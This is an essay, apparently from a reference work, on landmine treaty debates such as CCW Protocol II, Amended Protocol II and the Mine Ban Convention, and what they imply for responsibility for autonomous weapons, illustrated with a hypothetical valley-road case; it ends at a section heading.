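# Landmine treaty debates and responsibility for autonomous weapons

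## Mines, autonomous weapons and what it means to answer for an attack

A landmine is an explosive charge that soldiers place on or just below the ground and that goes off when a person or vehicle touches it, comes close to it or passes over it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without an operator's intervention. In both cases, a person decides to put the weapon in place, and the killing comes later, when nobody is deciding to attack that particular victim. States have argued about this problem with mines since the 1970s. They have met in Geneva about autonomous weapons since 2014, and much of the argument about mines has carried over to those meetings.

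Most of the debate about responsibility concerns the authoriser, the person with authority to order or approve a weapon's deployment, usually a military commander. The question is whether that person can answer for the death if a mine kills a farmer or a drone strikes the wrong truck.

Mines still kill and injure people. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the number of casualties in 2025 at at least 6,929, the highest annual total since 2020.

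### How a mine works

A mine needs a main charge and a fuze, the device that starts the explosion. Depending on the design, the fuze reacts to weight on a pressure plate, a pull on a tripwire, or the change in the magnetic field when a large steel object passes overhead. Once triggered, the fuze fires a small detonator, which sets off the main charge. A pressure plate responds only to weight, so a farmer who steps on it can set off the mine just as a soldier can.

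Anti-personnel mines are small, and a footstep is enough to set them off. Anti-vehicle mines (anti-tank mines, in older usage) hold several kilograms of explosive, and the common buried type usually needs a load of well over 100 kilograms. Normally, a person on foot can cross one unharmed, but a loaded bus will set it off.

Some anti-vehicle mines are more selective. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, describes the German PARM, a Cold War design that stands on a tripod beside the road and fires an armour-piercing warhead into the side of a passing tank. Its trigger is a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road, with a sensor that measures how much light gets through. A tank squeezes the cable hard enough to fire the mine, but a car does not. However, a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press on the cable just as sharply. PARM also switches itself off after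 a period of time. Engineers distinguish self-destruction, in which a built-in mechanism destroys the weapon after a set time, from self-deactivation, in which the weapon stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, has run out.

The mines discussed so far are all victim-activated, meaning that the person or vehicle they harm sets them off. A command-detonated mine explodes when an operator chooses to fire it. The American Claymore, which throws steel balls in one direction, can work either way. A soldier can watch the ground in front of it and fire it with a hand switch and firing wire, or fit a tripwire so that anyone who catches it sets off the mine. Responsibility for a command-detonated explosion looks much like responsibility for a rifle shot, and few people find it puzzling. The long dispute is about victim-activated mines, including Claymores fitted with tripwires.

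### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war, defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include mines. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is autonomous if, after a human activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force by matching a "target profile". A target profile is the set of readings, such as weight, heat or shape, that the weapon treats as a target. The definition does not require the matching to be sophisticated or to use AI. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, as well as software that only advises a human who then decides.

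One example already in use is the close-in weapon system, a radar-directed gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, such as the US Navy's Phalanx. In automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at a missile without a sailor picking the target, because a sailor would be too slow. According to the ICRC, militaries mostly use such systems against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians or with barriers to keep them out, and with an operator on hand who can call off the attack. Mines also fit the definition, as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and armies have used them with far less restraint.

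Sauer disagrees about the simplest mines. He argues that a tripwire mine is either on or off, so it selects nothing, and that only a mine whose sensors distinguish one vehicle from another has any autonomy, in a crude form. Official definitions have differed much more. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve of them. The British definition, from 2018, covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a test no mine will pass. The Dutch definition, from 2017, described a weapon that selects targets by predefined criteria after a human has deployed it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. A buried anti-tank mine comes close to meeting that definition. The characterization that states adopted in September 2026, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous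 Weapon Systems* (2026) examines phrase by phrase, contains no test of understanding.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, excerpted in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, already requires those who "authorize the use of" them to act with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Under the directive, the weapon should also finish its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or return to the operator for more input.

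### The law that applies to both

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight a war, whatever their reasons for fighting it. Three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check that the target is military, and to avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians.

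The ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and that they "remain accountable" for that judgment. The challenge of holding them to account is outside the scope of the ICRC's paper, which suggests how hard this is.

Four treaties form the background. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in annexed protocols, which now number five, as *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), explains. Two of the treaties in the table are CCW protocols on mines. States negotiated the Mine Ban Convention outside the CCW. It covers anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, but does not cover most anti-vehicle mines.

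| Treaty | Year | Type | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 1980 | Framework treaty | 128 |
| Protocol II to the CCW | 1980 | Restrictions on mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 96 |
| Amended Protocol II | 1996 | Revised restrictions on the same devices | 107 |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1997 | Ban on anti-personnel mines | 162 |

The CCW figures come from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* and date from March 2025. The Mine Ban figure comes from *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty*, by the mine-clearance charity MAG, and includes Lebanon, which acceded in May 2026. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow within months. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest set of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. China, Russia and the United States never joined the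 Mine Ban Treaty (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*), but all three belong to the CCW.

The CCW also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, through a Group of Governmental Experts that has met since 2017. The talks run by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in November 2026, and that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open.

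### The valley road

An invented case helps show where people disagree. A commander authorises a weapon to stop armoured vehicles on 4 kilometres of valley road for 72 hours. On the second day the weapon destroys a civilian bus. No operator chose the bus or approved the strike. The weapon comes in three versions.

In version (a), soldiers bury pressure-fuzed anti-vehicle mines in the road, and the weight of the bus sets one off. The remaining mines stay live after the 72 hours are up, until somebody digs them out.

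In version (b), the mines are scatterable, meaning that aircraft, artillery or a vehicle-mounted launcher spreads them across the road, and each one self-destructs at the end of the 72 hours. Their fuzes are no better than those of the buried mines at distinguishing a bus from a troop carrier. The timer protects anyone who drives up the valley on day four, but not the passengers on the bus, which arrives on day two.

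Version (c) uses munitions guided by an AI classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort sensor readings into categories. As the munitions wait near the road, the classifier compares each passing vehicle with a profile of armoured vehicles, and it wrongly matches the bus to that profile. Sauer imagines a successor to PARM that would fire only at something as heavy as a main battle tank that also looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72, and he notes that some mines now coming onto the market work in a similar way. He thinks such a mine would be safer for civilians than the old one, and he is probably right about the truck with the pebble. But a classifier works with probabilities, and he leaves open whether one false alarm in a million would be good enough, or one in ten million. An enemy might also learn to fool the classifier.

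In all three versions, the commander chose the road, the hours and the kind of target. The case does not specify what the commander knew about civilian traffic in the valley, whether anyone put up warning signs, or how the weapon had performed in tests, because some of the positions depend on those facts.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

People who say that someone must be responsible for the bus may have any of five things in mind.

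People who ask who answers for an attack may mean the state, which is responsible under international law for its own wrongful acts, including those of its army. The expert group's 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, confirms that this holds when an autonomous weapon is involved. A state that has broken the law must stop and make reparation. But a civilian death does not by itself prove a breach, because international humanitarian law does not prohibit all accidental harm.

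Direct criminal liability falls on an individual, who may go to prison. It requires that the person committed, ordered or assisted a war crime with the state of mind specified for that crime. A prosecutor in the valley road case would look for evidence of what the commander intended and knew, and the fact that the commander gave the order would be of little help.

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. It applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and none has in the bus case as described so far. The term causes a lot of confusion because it sounds as though it should cover the case automatically.

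A duty to clear mines or compensate victims can exist without any wrongdoing. Amended Protocol II has an article on removing minefields. *The Lasting Promise of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* sets out how that convention obliges its parties to clear contaminated land and assist victims. Even if a court finds that every soldier involved in version (a) behaved properly, someone has to remove the leftover mines, and someone might owe the passengers' families money.

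Courts do not settle moral blame. An acquitted commander may still deserve blame for not asking whether a bus used the road, while another may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask. Philosophers also worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong for which no human can fairly be held responsible. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this gap troubling wherever armed forces use AI, and most of all where the AI applies force.

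The answers can differ. A state might pay compensation for the bus while nobody stands trial, or a commander might be blameless while the state is in breach. According to Digital Watch, the principles that the expert group's chair put forward after its 2020 session place the duties of IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". This excludes the weapon itself but leaves open which of several people is responsible, and in which of the five senses.

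### The question and four answers to it

Can accountability for the bus rest with the commander who authorised the weapon? If so, in which sense, and does the answer change between the buried mine, the mine with a timer and the munition with a classifier? Four positions have formed, and each of them has appeared in the debates on mines as well as in those on autonomous weapons:

- Whoever authorises the deployment answers for it under existing law.
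- An authoriser can answer only for a weapon with limits on its time, place and target.
- No authoriser can answer for a weapon that a person sets off, so states should ban such weapons.
- The state should answer for the harm, whoever was at fault.

Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) divides governments into three camps. Some, including Israel, Russia and the United States, find existing law sufficient. Others, such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a complete ban. A large middle group, including Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The camps differ over what new law to write, so they only partly overlap with the positions on who can answer for a death, and none corresponds to the view that the state should pay regardless of fault. Some parties hold two positions at once. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked states both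 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. All three versions of the valley road weapon were meant for targets of that kind, but a bus set off each one.

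## The view that whoever authorises deployment answers under existing law

On this view, whoever decided to put the weapon on the road in the valley road case is responsible, because the law of war already regulates that decision and an investigator or a court can judge it afterwards. The United States wrote in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the expert group, that "persons are responsible for their individual decisions to use weapons with autonomous functions". In 2024 the Russian Federation was more specific, placing responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use.

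States that wanted to keep their landmines made this argument before the talks on autonomous weapons began. They said that whether a mine is lawful depends on how soldiers use it, so the duties fall on those who lay it.

### The 1980 rules on mines

For most of the twentieth century, hardly any law dealt specifically with landmines. Carnahan, a US Air Force lawyer who belonged to the American delegation at the 1979–80 conference that wrote the first rules, notes in *The Law of Land Mine Warfare* that the Hague Regulations of 1907 left them out, although the same conference produced a separate treaty on mines at sea. Carnahan found only one recent treatise, by Morris Greenspan, that discussed whether landmines needed special rules. Greenspan judged them by their use. An army could mine a position it was defending, or the road behind it as it retreated, but a raiding force that mined enemy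 territory generally could not ensure that the mines spared civilians. Mines that aircraft and artillery could scatter made this worry pressing and helped bring states to negotiate.

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), Protocol II to the CCW, defines a mine as a weapon that a person or vehicle sets off, but leaves the weapon lawful. It prohibits indiscriminate use, which Article 3 defines as a kind of "placement". Soldiers break this rule if they place mines that are neither on a military objective nor directed against one, deliver them by a method that cannot be directed at a specific objective, or can expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

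The word "placement" supports this view most. Nobody fires a buried mine, so the drafters applied distinction and proportionality to the laying, when a person who can obey these rules is still present. Whether the commander in version (a) used mines indiscriminately depends on what anyone could have expected when the soldiers buried them. The destruction of the bus on day two is at most evidence of what could have been expected then.

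Other articles specify what careful use involves. Article 4 prohibits hand-laid mines in towns and villages where no ground fighting is going on or seems imminent, unless the mines are on or close to an enemy military objective or the force protects civilians with measures such as signs, sentries or fences. Article 5 restricts remotely delivered mines, like the scatterable ones in version (b), to areas that are military objectives or contain them. The force must also either be able to record accurately where the mines land or fit each one with an effective neutralising mechanism, such as a timer. It must warn civilians of a drop that may affect them, "unless circumstances do not permit". Article 7 requires the parties to a conflict to record every minefield they planned in advance and to use those records to protect civilians once active hostilities end. They need only "endeavour" to keep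 records of other minefields.

The protocol is weaker on who is responsible if something goes wrong. Under Article 9, the parties need only try to agree on help with clearing the mines. No article mentions a commander or sets a penalty. The duties either fall on "the parties to a conflict" or are written in the passive, without naming who must carry them out. Holding an individual responsible therefore requires other law, such as military discipline or a national criminal code.

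### Responsible and irresponsible use

In the mid-1990s, mines were killing or maiming more than 26,000 people a year, according to a US State Department estimate cited by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. The parties to the CCW met in 1995 and 1996 to revise the protocol, and governments that intended to keep their mines needed to explain the casualties.

China attributed the suffering from landmines to "irresponsible use", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996). At the same meeting, Russia welcomed a move from long-lived mines to ones with a limited service life, which it considered more selective and humane, but warned that stricter military requirements would deter states that might otherwise join. Like China, the American delegate blamed the way mines were used, citing the "disastrous effects of the indiscriminate use of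 land-mines" in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996).

According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), the United States held that an area of land can itself be a military objective if denying it to the enemy offers a definite military advantage. On that reading, the valley road is the target, so mines laid across it are directed at a military objective even before any vehicle arrives. Harm to the bus then counts as incidental damage, which the law allows if it is not excessive.

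In its statement on the revised text, Pakistan insisted that no provision could affect the right of peoples under colonial rule or foreign occupation to struggle for self-determination, a point that had little to do with careful use. The Institute for Policy Studies, which sympathised with the campaign for a ban, accuses India and China of using the consensus rule to water down the text. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later described the outcome as the right balance between humanitarian concerns and self-defence.

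The United States wanted to go beyond the status quo by adding a mechanism for investigating violations, but it did not get one. It called the revised protocol a first step towards eliminating anti-personnel mines. However, the conference president reported that many states regarded such mines as an indispensable military asset.

Afghanistan's delegate, Mr Tandar, was unimpressed by talk of "responsible or irresponsible use". According to the United Nations record of the closing session, he asked who would be bold enough to call the Soviet Union, whose forces had mined his country, "irresponsible". A standard of responsible use does little for victims if no one will tell a powerful user that it has broken it.

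### People and not machines

The same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons with few changes. The American paper of 2017 points out that the law requires people to use a homing missile in a way that respects distinction and proportionality, and has never required the missile itself to work out whether its target is a military objective. Each duty falls on whoever has the authority to make the decision it calls for, so the commander in charge of an attack decides whether a warning is feasible. Engineers can also answer for wrongdoing in developing or testing the weapon, at least under domestic law. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) describes military doctrine and procedures as standards of responsible use, against which a state can hold commanders and operators to account under its own law.

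Two years after its first paper, the United States itself compared autonomous weapons with mines in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). In its example, a commander who fears a tank attack lays anti-tank mines at a mountain pass without knowing which tanks will come, or whether any will. The paper puts this in the same category as an active protection system that shoots down incoming rockets. The commander can satisfy distinction by intending to hit only military objectives and choosing a system reliable enough to do so, or by treating the area itself as the objective. Proportionality requires the commander to estimate the risk to civilians before activating the system. Precautions to consider are warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms, all familiar from mines. The paper even suggests that an autonomous system that picked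 out enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than a marked and monitored minefield, in which case using it could be a precaution the commander ought to take.

The United States acknowledges that this kind of accountability has limits. Accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if civilians die. A court must judge commanders on the information they had at the time and on whether they acted in good faith. Commanders therefore have to be able to justify authorising deployment, but they may meet that standard even when the weapon kills many civilians.

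According to the 2019 American paper, the rules govern "attacks", and activating a weapon "might not constitute an 'attack' at all". This is a problem for the view because, if machines have no duties and activating one is not an attack, it is hard to say when the human attacked. The 1980 Protocol avoids this problem for mines by regulating their placement, but the American paper does not resolve it for other weapons.

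Nathan Wood, who works on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues more firmly against a responsibility gap in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). He starts from the legal definition of attacks as "acts of violence". He reasons that only an agent can act, and an autonomous weapon is not an agent. It "executes processes" on someone's behalf, much as a shell follows its trajectory, so any breach must be traced to the choices of the person who deployed it. Wood credits an early version of this argument to Michael Schmitt, who in 2012 published a reply to Human Rights Watch's case against such weapons.

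Wood tests the argument on an enemy command centre in a city, with up to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a bomb that will kill everyone in the building, or send an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a janitor's mop for a rifle, and will probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A critic might object that the drone aims at the janitor, while the bomb kills him incidentally. Wood replies that the attacker is targeting the command centre in both cases, and that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone. The attacker would also have to prefer the drone, because it is expected to do less harm.

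The argument is persuasive for a building already identified as a military target, but less so for the valley road, where no particular vehicle is the target when the commander gives the order. To treat the two cases alike, holders of this view must rely on either the American claim that the road itself can be the objective or the claim that intending to hit "armoured vehicles, if any come" is specific enough. Wood does discuss an anti-tank weapon in an area with civilian construction vehicles. He concedes that the risk to those vehicles might make a particular use unlawful, but attributes this to the choice of weapon for the task.

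States have jointly endorsed part of this reasoning. In November 2019 the parties to the CCW adopted eleven guiding principles, ten of which the expert group had drafted in 2018, according to the disarmament group Article 36 (2019). PAX (2019), a Dutch peace organisation, quotes two of their central ideas, that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" and that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But agreement was limited. The chair's summary of that year's discussions (United Nations, 2019) records a split over whether autonomy could open an accountability gap. Some participants also thought that human judgement was meaningful only if exercised close in time to the attack, a condition no minefield could meet.

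Turkey made the most recent statement of this view on 4 September 2026, when the expert group was about to adopt its set of elements, the draft content for an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey agreed to join the consensus but first put its interpretation on record. It said that references in the text to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey reads the word "must" in the text as restating obligations that each state already has.

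Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the most detailed rules on distinction and precautions, and it declined to accept that the "must" paragraphs reflect custom binding on everyone. The United States has not joined the treaty either. Russia wants every state to join it, as it explained in *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* (2019). These governments agree that existing law suffices but disagree on what that law is, so a Turkish commander and a Russian one could authorise the same weapon on the same road under different written duties.

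### What the mine precedent can prove

If mines are lawful and those who lay them have duties, then a gap of hours or weeks between the decision to lay a mine and a death cannot by itself rule out responsibility. This part of the argument is sound, since the 1980 Protocol shows that states can regulate unsupervised weapons by assigning duties to the person or army that deploys them.

A rule can assign responsibility for decades without leading to a single prosecution, and the original Protocol II does not show that anyone was ever held responsible for a mine. It contained no penalty, and states added penal sanctions for serious violations only in 1996, with Amended Protocol II.

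Opponents also cite the history of landmine law as a reason to doubt that existing law is adequate for autonomous weapons. Mines already came under the general rules of distinction and proportionality, yet states found it necessary to write special rules in 1980, tighten them in 1996 and, in most cases, ban anti-personnel mines altogether from 1997. Human Rights Watch (2019) told the expert group that it had repeatedly heard "existing IHL is adequate" about other weapons, and that states had often recognised the need for new law anyway.

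The reply, which goes back to China's phrase of 1996, is that armies that scattered mines without records or warnings were misusing them, and that an army that ignores one rule will ignore the next. Recent evidence supports this. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, and describes Russian operators deliberately hunting civilians through a live video link. The operators had full human control, and the law clearly prohibits attacking civilians. But Russia also argues in Geneva that faithful implementation of existing law will solve the problem. Its conduct supports the claim that misuse causes the harm, and also makes it hard to rely on existing law as the remedy.

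For mines, the reply is only partly true, because some of the law was missing. The 1980 Protocol did not cover civil wars, such as the one in which many of Angola's mines were laid, until the 1996 revision extended it to internal conflicts. By then only 57 states had joined the CCW. Even full compliance would have left much of the harm unaddressed. The commander in version (a) could plan the minefield, record it, post warnings and reasonably expect few civilians on the road, and the protocol would still not oblige anybody to dig up the mines on day four. If a farmer stepped on one years later, that would not necessarily mean any soldier had misused it. Australia told the 1996 conference that it had only ever used anti-personnel mines in line with legal and humanitarian norms, but had still concluded that the only sane course was to eliminate them.

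Supporters of this view could answer that leftover mines are a problem because they last so long, that a timer solves this, and that a weapon that destroys itself after 72 hours should not be judged like one that lasts for decades. That seems right for versions (b) and (c), at least for day four, but the timer does not protect the passengers on day two. Supporters who give this answer also concede that a timer may affect whether a commander can properly authorise the weapon, whereas the American paper treats self-destruction as one precaution among several to consider.

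In all three versions of the valley road case, they would hold the commander answerable for the decision to deploy the weapon. They would judge that decision by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out about civilian traffic, the weapon's reliability and the available precautions. If the decision was reasonable, the destruction of the bus broke no law and the commander is not guilty of anything. If the commander knew that a bus was due and did nothing about it, the commander is at fault, whichever weapon struck it.

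## The view that an authoriser can answer only for weapons limited in time, place and target

American officials list a timer among the precautions a commander might consider. Other governments and some campaigners treat such a limit as a condition for authorising the weapon. They argue that a commander takes responsibility for what a weapon does within limits set beforehand on how long it stays dangerous, where, and against what. Outside those limits, nobody has judged whether an attack would be lawful, because nobody could have known enough to do so. A commander can find out whether a bus uses the valley road this week, but not who will use it in five years, when a buried mine may still be live.

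### One hour at sea

The idea is older than the 1980 rules on landmines. The 1907 Hague conference did not regulate landmines, but it adopted Hague Convention VIII on mines at sea. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines, which drift and explode when a hull touches them, unless the mines are built to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines may stay live for longer, but must become harmless as soon as they break away from their moorings.

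The hour starts when the crew that laid the mine loses control of it, however long the mine has been in the water. While the ship stays close, its crew can see roughly where the mines are and warn off a merchant vessel. Once the ship has left, a two-knot current carries a mine two nautical miles in an hour, so someone who knows where the ship left it still has a fair idea of where it is, but after a week nobody does. An anchored mine needs no time limit because its cable keeps it where the crew put it.

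Article 1 does not mention blame or punishment, so it can hardly be called a rule about who answers for a sinking. But the one-hour limit makes most sense if the drafters thought that a navy could justify leaving a weapon live only while somebody controlled it or at least knew where it was.

The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

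### What the 1996 rules let a commander know

On land, states came closest to the Hague approach with Amended Protocol II, or *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996). Some of its rules apply to every mine. Under Article 3, a force must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and in deciding what is feasible it must consider the effect on local people "for the duration of the minefield", so a commander has to think beyond the day the mines are laid. In 1980, the duty to warn civilians covered only remotely delivered mines. It now covers any mines that may affect them, with the same exception where circumstances do not permit a warning.

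Article 5 is the clearest case of a limit as a condition of lawful use. It covers anti-personnel mines other than remotely delivered ones, and lets the commander limit them in either time or place. Mines limited in time must self-destruct, with self-deactivation as a back-up, to the standard in the protocol's Technical Annex. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Long-lived mines are lawful inside a marked perimeter that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. The force must clear them before it abandons the area, unless it hands the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

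A commander who uses a timer knows roughly when the danger will end but may have no idea who walks through the field before then. If the minefield is fenced and guarded instead, the commander does not need to know when the mines will stop working, because soldiers can see who approaches and turn them back.

Fencing has a weakness that a timer lacks, because Article 5 excuses a force from guarding and clearing the field if enemy action drives it from the area. The long-lived mines then stay active with nobody from that force watching them, although enemy troops who take the ground must protect the field as far as they can. The Hague drafters were stricter about drifting mines, which they required to become harmless soon after the layer lost control of them.

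The protocol has a special rule for Claymores fitted with tripwires. Soldiers may use one without a fence for at most 72 hours, if it is right beside the unit that placed it and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. These limits on time and place, together with human supervision, are about as close as the protocol comes to keeping the authoriser in charge of each explosion.

Under Article 6, remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must meet the 30-day and 120-day standard, and fencing them off is not an alternative. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a mechanism that destroys or disables them, plus a back-up, only "to the extent feasible". According to the United Nations record, China told the closing session that it read this as allowing remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines without an effective mechanism.

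Article 9 requires the parties to record all their mines, whereas the 1980 text required this only for minefields planned in advance. For mines laid by hand, the record must locate the minefield relative to at least two reference points and give the mines' type, number, fuze, lifetime and time of laying. For remotely delivered mines, the record need only give the estimated area, usually by its corners, and the self-destruction period. A commander who relies on such a record knows roughly which area is dangerous, but not where each mine lies.

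Put together, the limits look like this:

| Weapon | Limit in time | Limit in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine, guarded field | None, but the force must clear it before leaving | Marked, monitored and protected perimeter |
| Hand-laid anti-personnel mine, elsewhere | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 days | Recorded location |
| Claymore-type mine with tripwire, no fence | 72 hours | Beside the unit, in a monitored area |
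| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 days | Estimated area on record |
| Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mine | Timer "to the extent feasible" | Estimated area on record |
| Hand-laid anti-vehicle mine | None | Recorded location |

The last row describes version (a) of the valley road case. The commander who buries anti-vehicle mines must record them, take feasible precautions and normally warn civilians, but does not have to fit timers or fence the area. Version (b) is odd because Article 2 does not count mines as remotely delivered if they are launched from the ground less than 500 metres away. The same anti-vehicle mine therefore needs a timer, where feasible, if an aircraft drops it, but not if a truck launches it 400 metres.

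### The bargaining over days and percentages

Governments reached these figures by bargaining, with existing stockpiles in mind, rather than from any theory of what a commander can answer for. The first round, in Vienna in autumn 1995, stalled over self-destruction, whether mines had to be detectable, and how long states could take to comply. The parties met again in Geneva in January 1996 to discuss only those points. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference on Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Concludes First Resumed Session* (1996), delegations seemed ready to accept a failure rate of 10 per cent for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, while many wanted 5 per cent. Proposals for the mines' maximum life ranged from 30 to 120 days. The final text set 30 days for the main mechanism and 120 for the back-up. Croatia regretted that the conference had settled for 90 per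 cent effectiveness.

The transition period was harder to agree on. Proposals in January ranged from three to 17 years, and the conference president suggested eight. The parties settled on up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force, for mines made before that date. Switzerland calculated that the technical rules would not fully apply for 11 or 12 years. Australia said a few states had made the long delay a precondition for agreement, and the United States also considered nine years excessive. States that used the delay had to minimise their use of non-compliant mines, and their older mines still needed at least one of the two mechanisms.

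Delegates also disagreed about which limit mattered most. India wanted to confine anti-personnel mines to the long-term defence of borders and to ban remotely delivered mines. Its delegate argued that nobody could accurately locate or map such mines, with or without a self-destruct mechanism. The conference instead accepted uncertainty about where the mines landed in exchange for a limit on how long they stayed active. India had a point, because a timer does not help a commander find out whether mines have landed in a field or in the village next to it.

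### American policy on mines that destroy themselves

The United States has relied on timers more openly than any other government, using a limit on time as a substitute for limits on place and target.

In June 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines and would look for ways to eventually join the Mine Ban Convention, as Just Security reported. It also barred American forces from using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The Trump administration cancelled this policy in 2020, arguing that the restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". It allowed regional commanders to use "non-persistent" mines, which are designed to self-destruct and self-deactivate, in exceptional circumstances. The Department of Defense put the chance of an American mine remaining active after its set period at six in a million.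 In response, FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, cites a government audit that found far higher failure rates in the Gulf War.

President Biden restored the Korean exception in 2022. His White House cited the mines' "disproportionate impact on civilians, including children" (quoted in ScheerPost, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* reports that the United States was sending Ukraine Claymores that year for command detonation, which the Mine Ban Convention permits. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply victim-activated anti-personnel mines as well. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin said that Russian forces were now leading their attacks with infantry on foot and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down (The Moscow Times, 2024). According to the Stimson Center, a second batch followed twelve days after the first.

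On 2 December 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew the Biden policy and issued an interim one. The Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, argues that mines slow and channel an enemy, protect outnumbered troops, and save manpower and ammunition. Mark Esper had defended the 2020 policy in almost the same words (The Washington Times, 2022). The interim policy sets no geographic limits. Regional commanders approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and notify the Secretary afterwards. Hegseth asked for a recommended permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim one applies until he signs a permanent one.

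The interim policy is stricter than Amended Protocol II in one respect. Every activated American mine, including anti-vehicle mines laid by hand, must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and must have a back-up, so an American commander could not authorise version (a) of the valley road weapon. The department also encourages the services to evaluate systems that soldiers can switch on remotely when a threat appears and off when it passes. Such systems would give the commander something close to the control that the Hague drafters had in mind.

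Every change of policy from 2020 onwards kept the timer, while the limit on place was added and later removed. The department argued in 2025 that mines which reliably self-destruct "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks", so commanders can be trusted to decide where to use them. This does not follow, because a timer reduces the risk to people who come later but has little bearing on whether the mines are near a village today.

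Mines found near the Iranian city of Shiraz in March 2026 illustrate the problem. Munitions experts identified them, from photographs of a residential area, as the American BLU-91/B, an anti-tank mine that aircraft scatter from the Gator system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this as apparently the first American use of mines in more than two decades. Iranian state television reported several deaths. US Central Command declined to comment, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. In the same report, Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch points out that the self-destruct mechanism is itself a danger. A mine may explode hours or days after landing, without warning to anyone nearby.

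In a letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked where and when American forces had used the system, what they had done to keep it out of populated areas, and whether they had warned civilians. An investigator trying to hold an authoriser to account would need the same answers. If the mines were American, they had a limited life, but their location makes the decision to drop them look hard to defend.

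Machines may soon lay mines too. Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that the Army is testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can cover 32 acres with up to 960 mines. A person would still choose the area, but there might be no soldier there to see who lives in it.

### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

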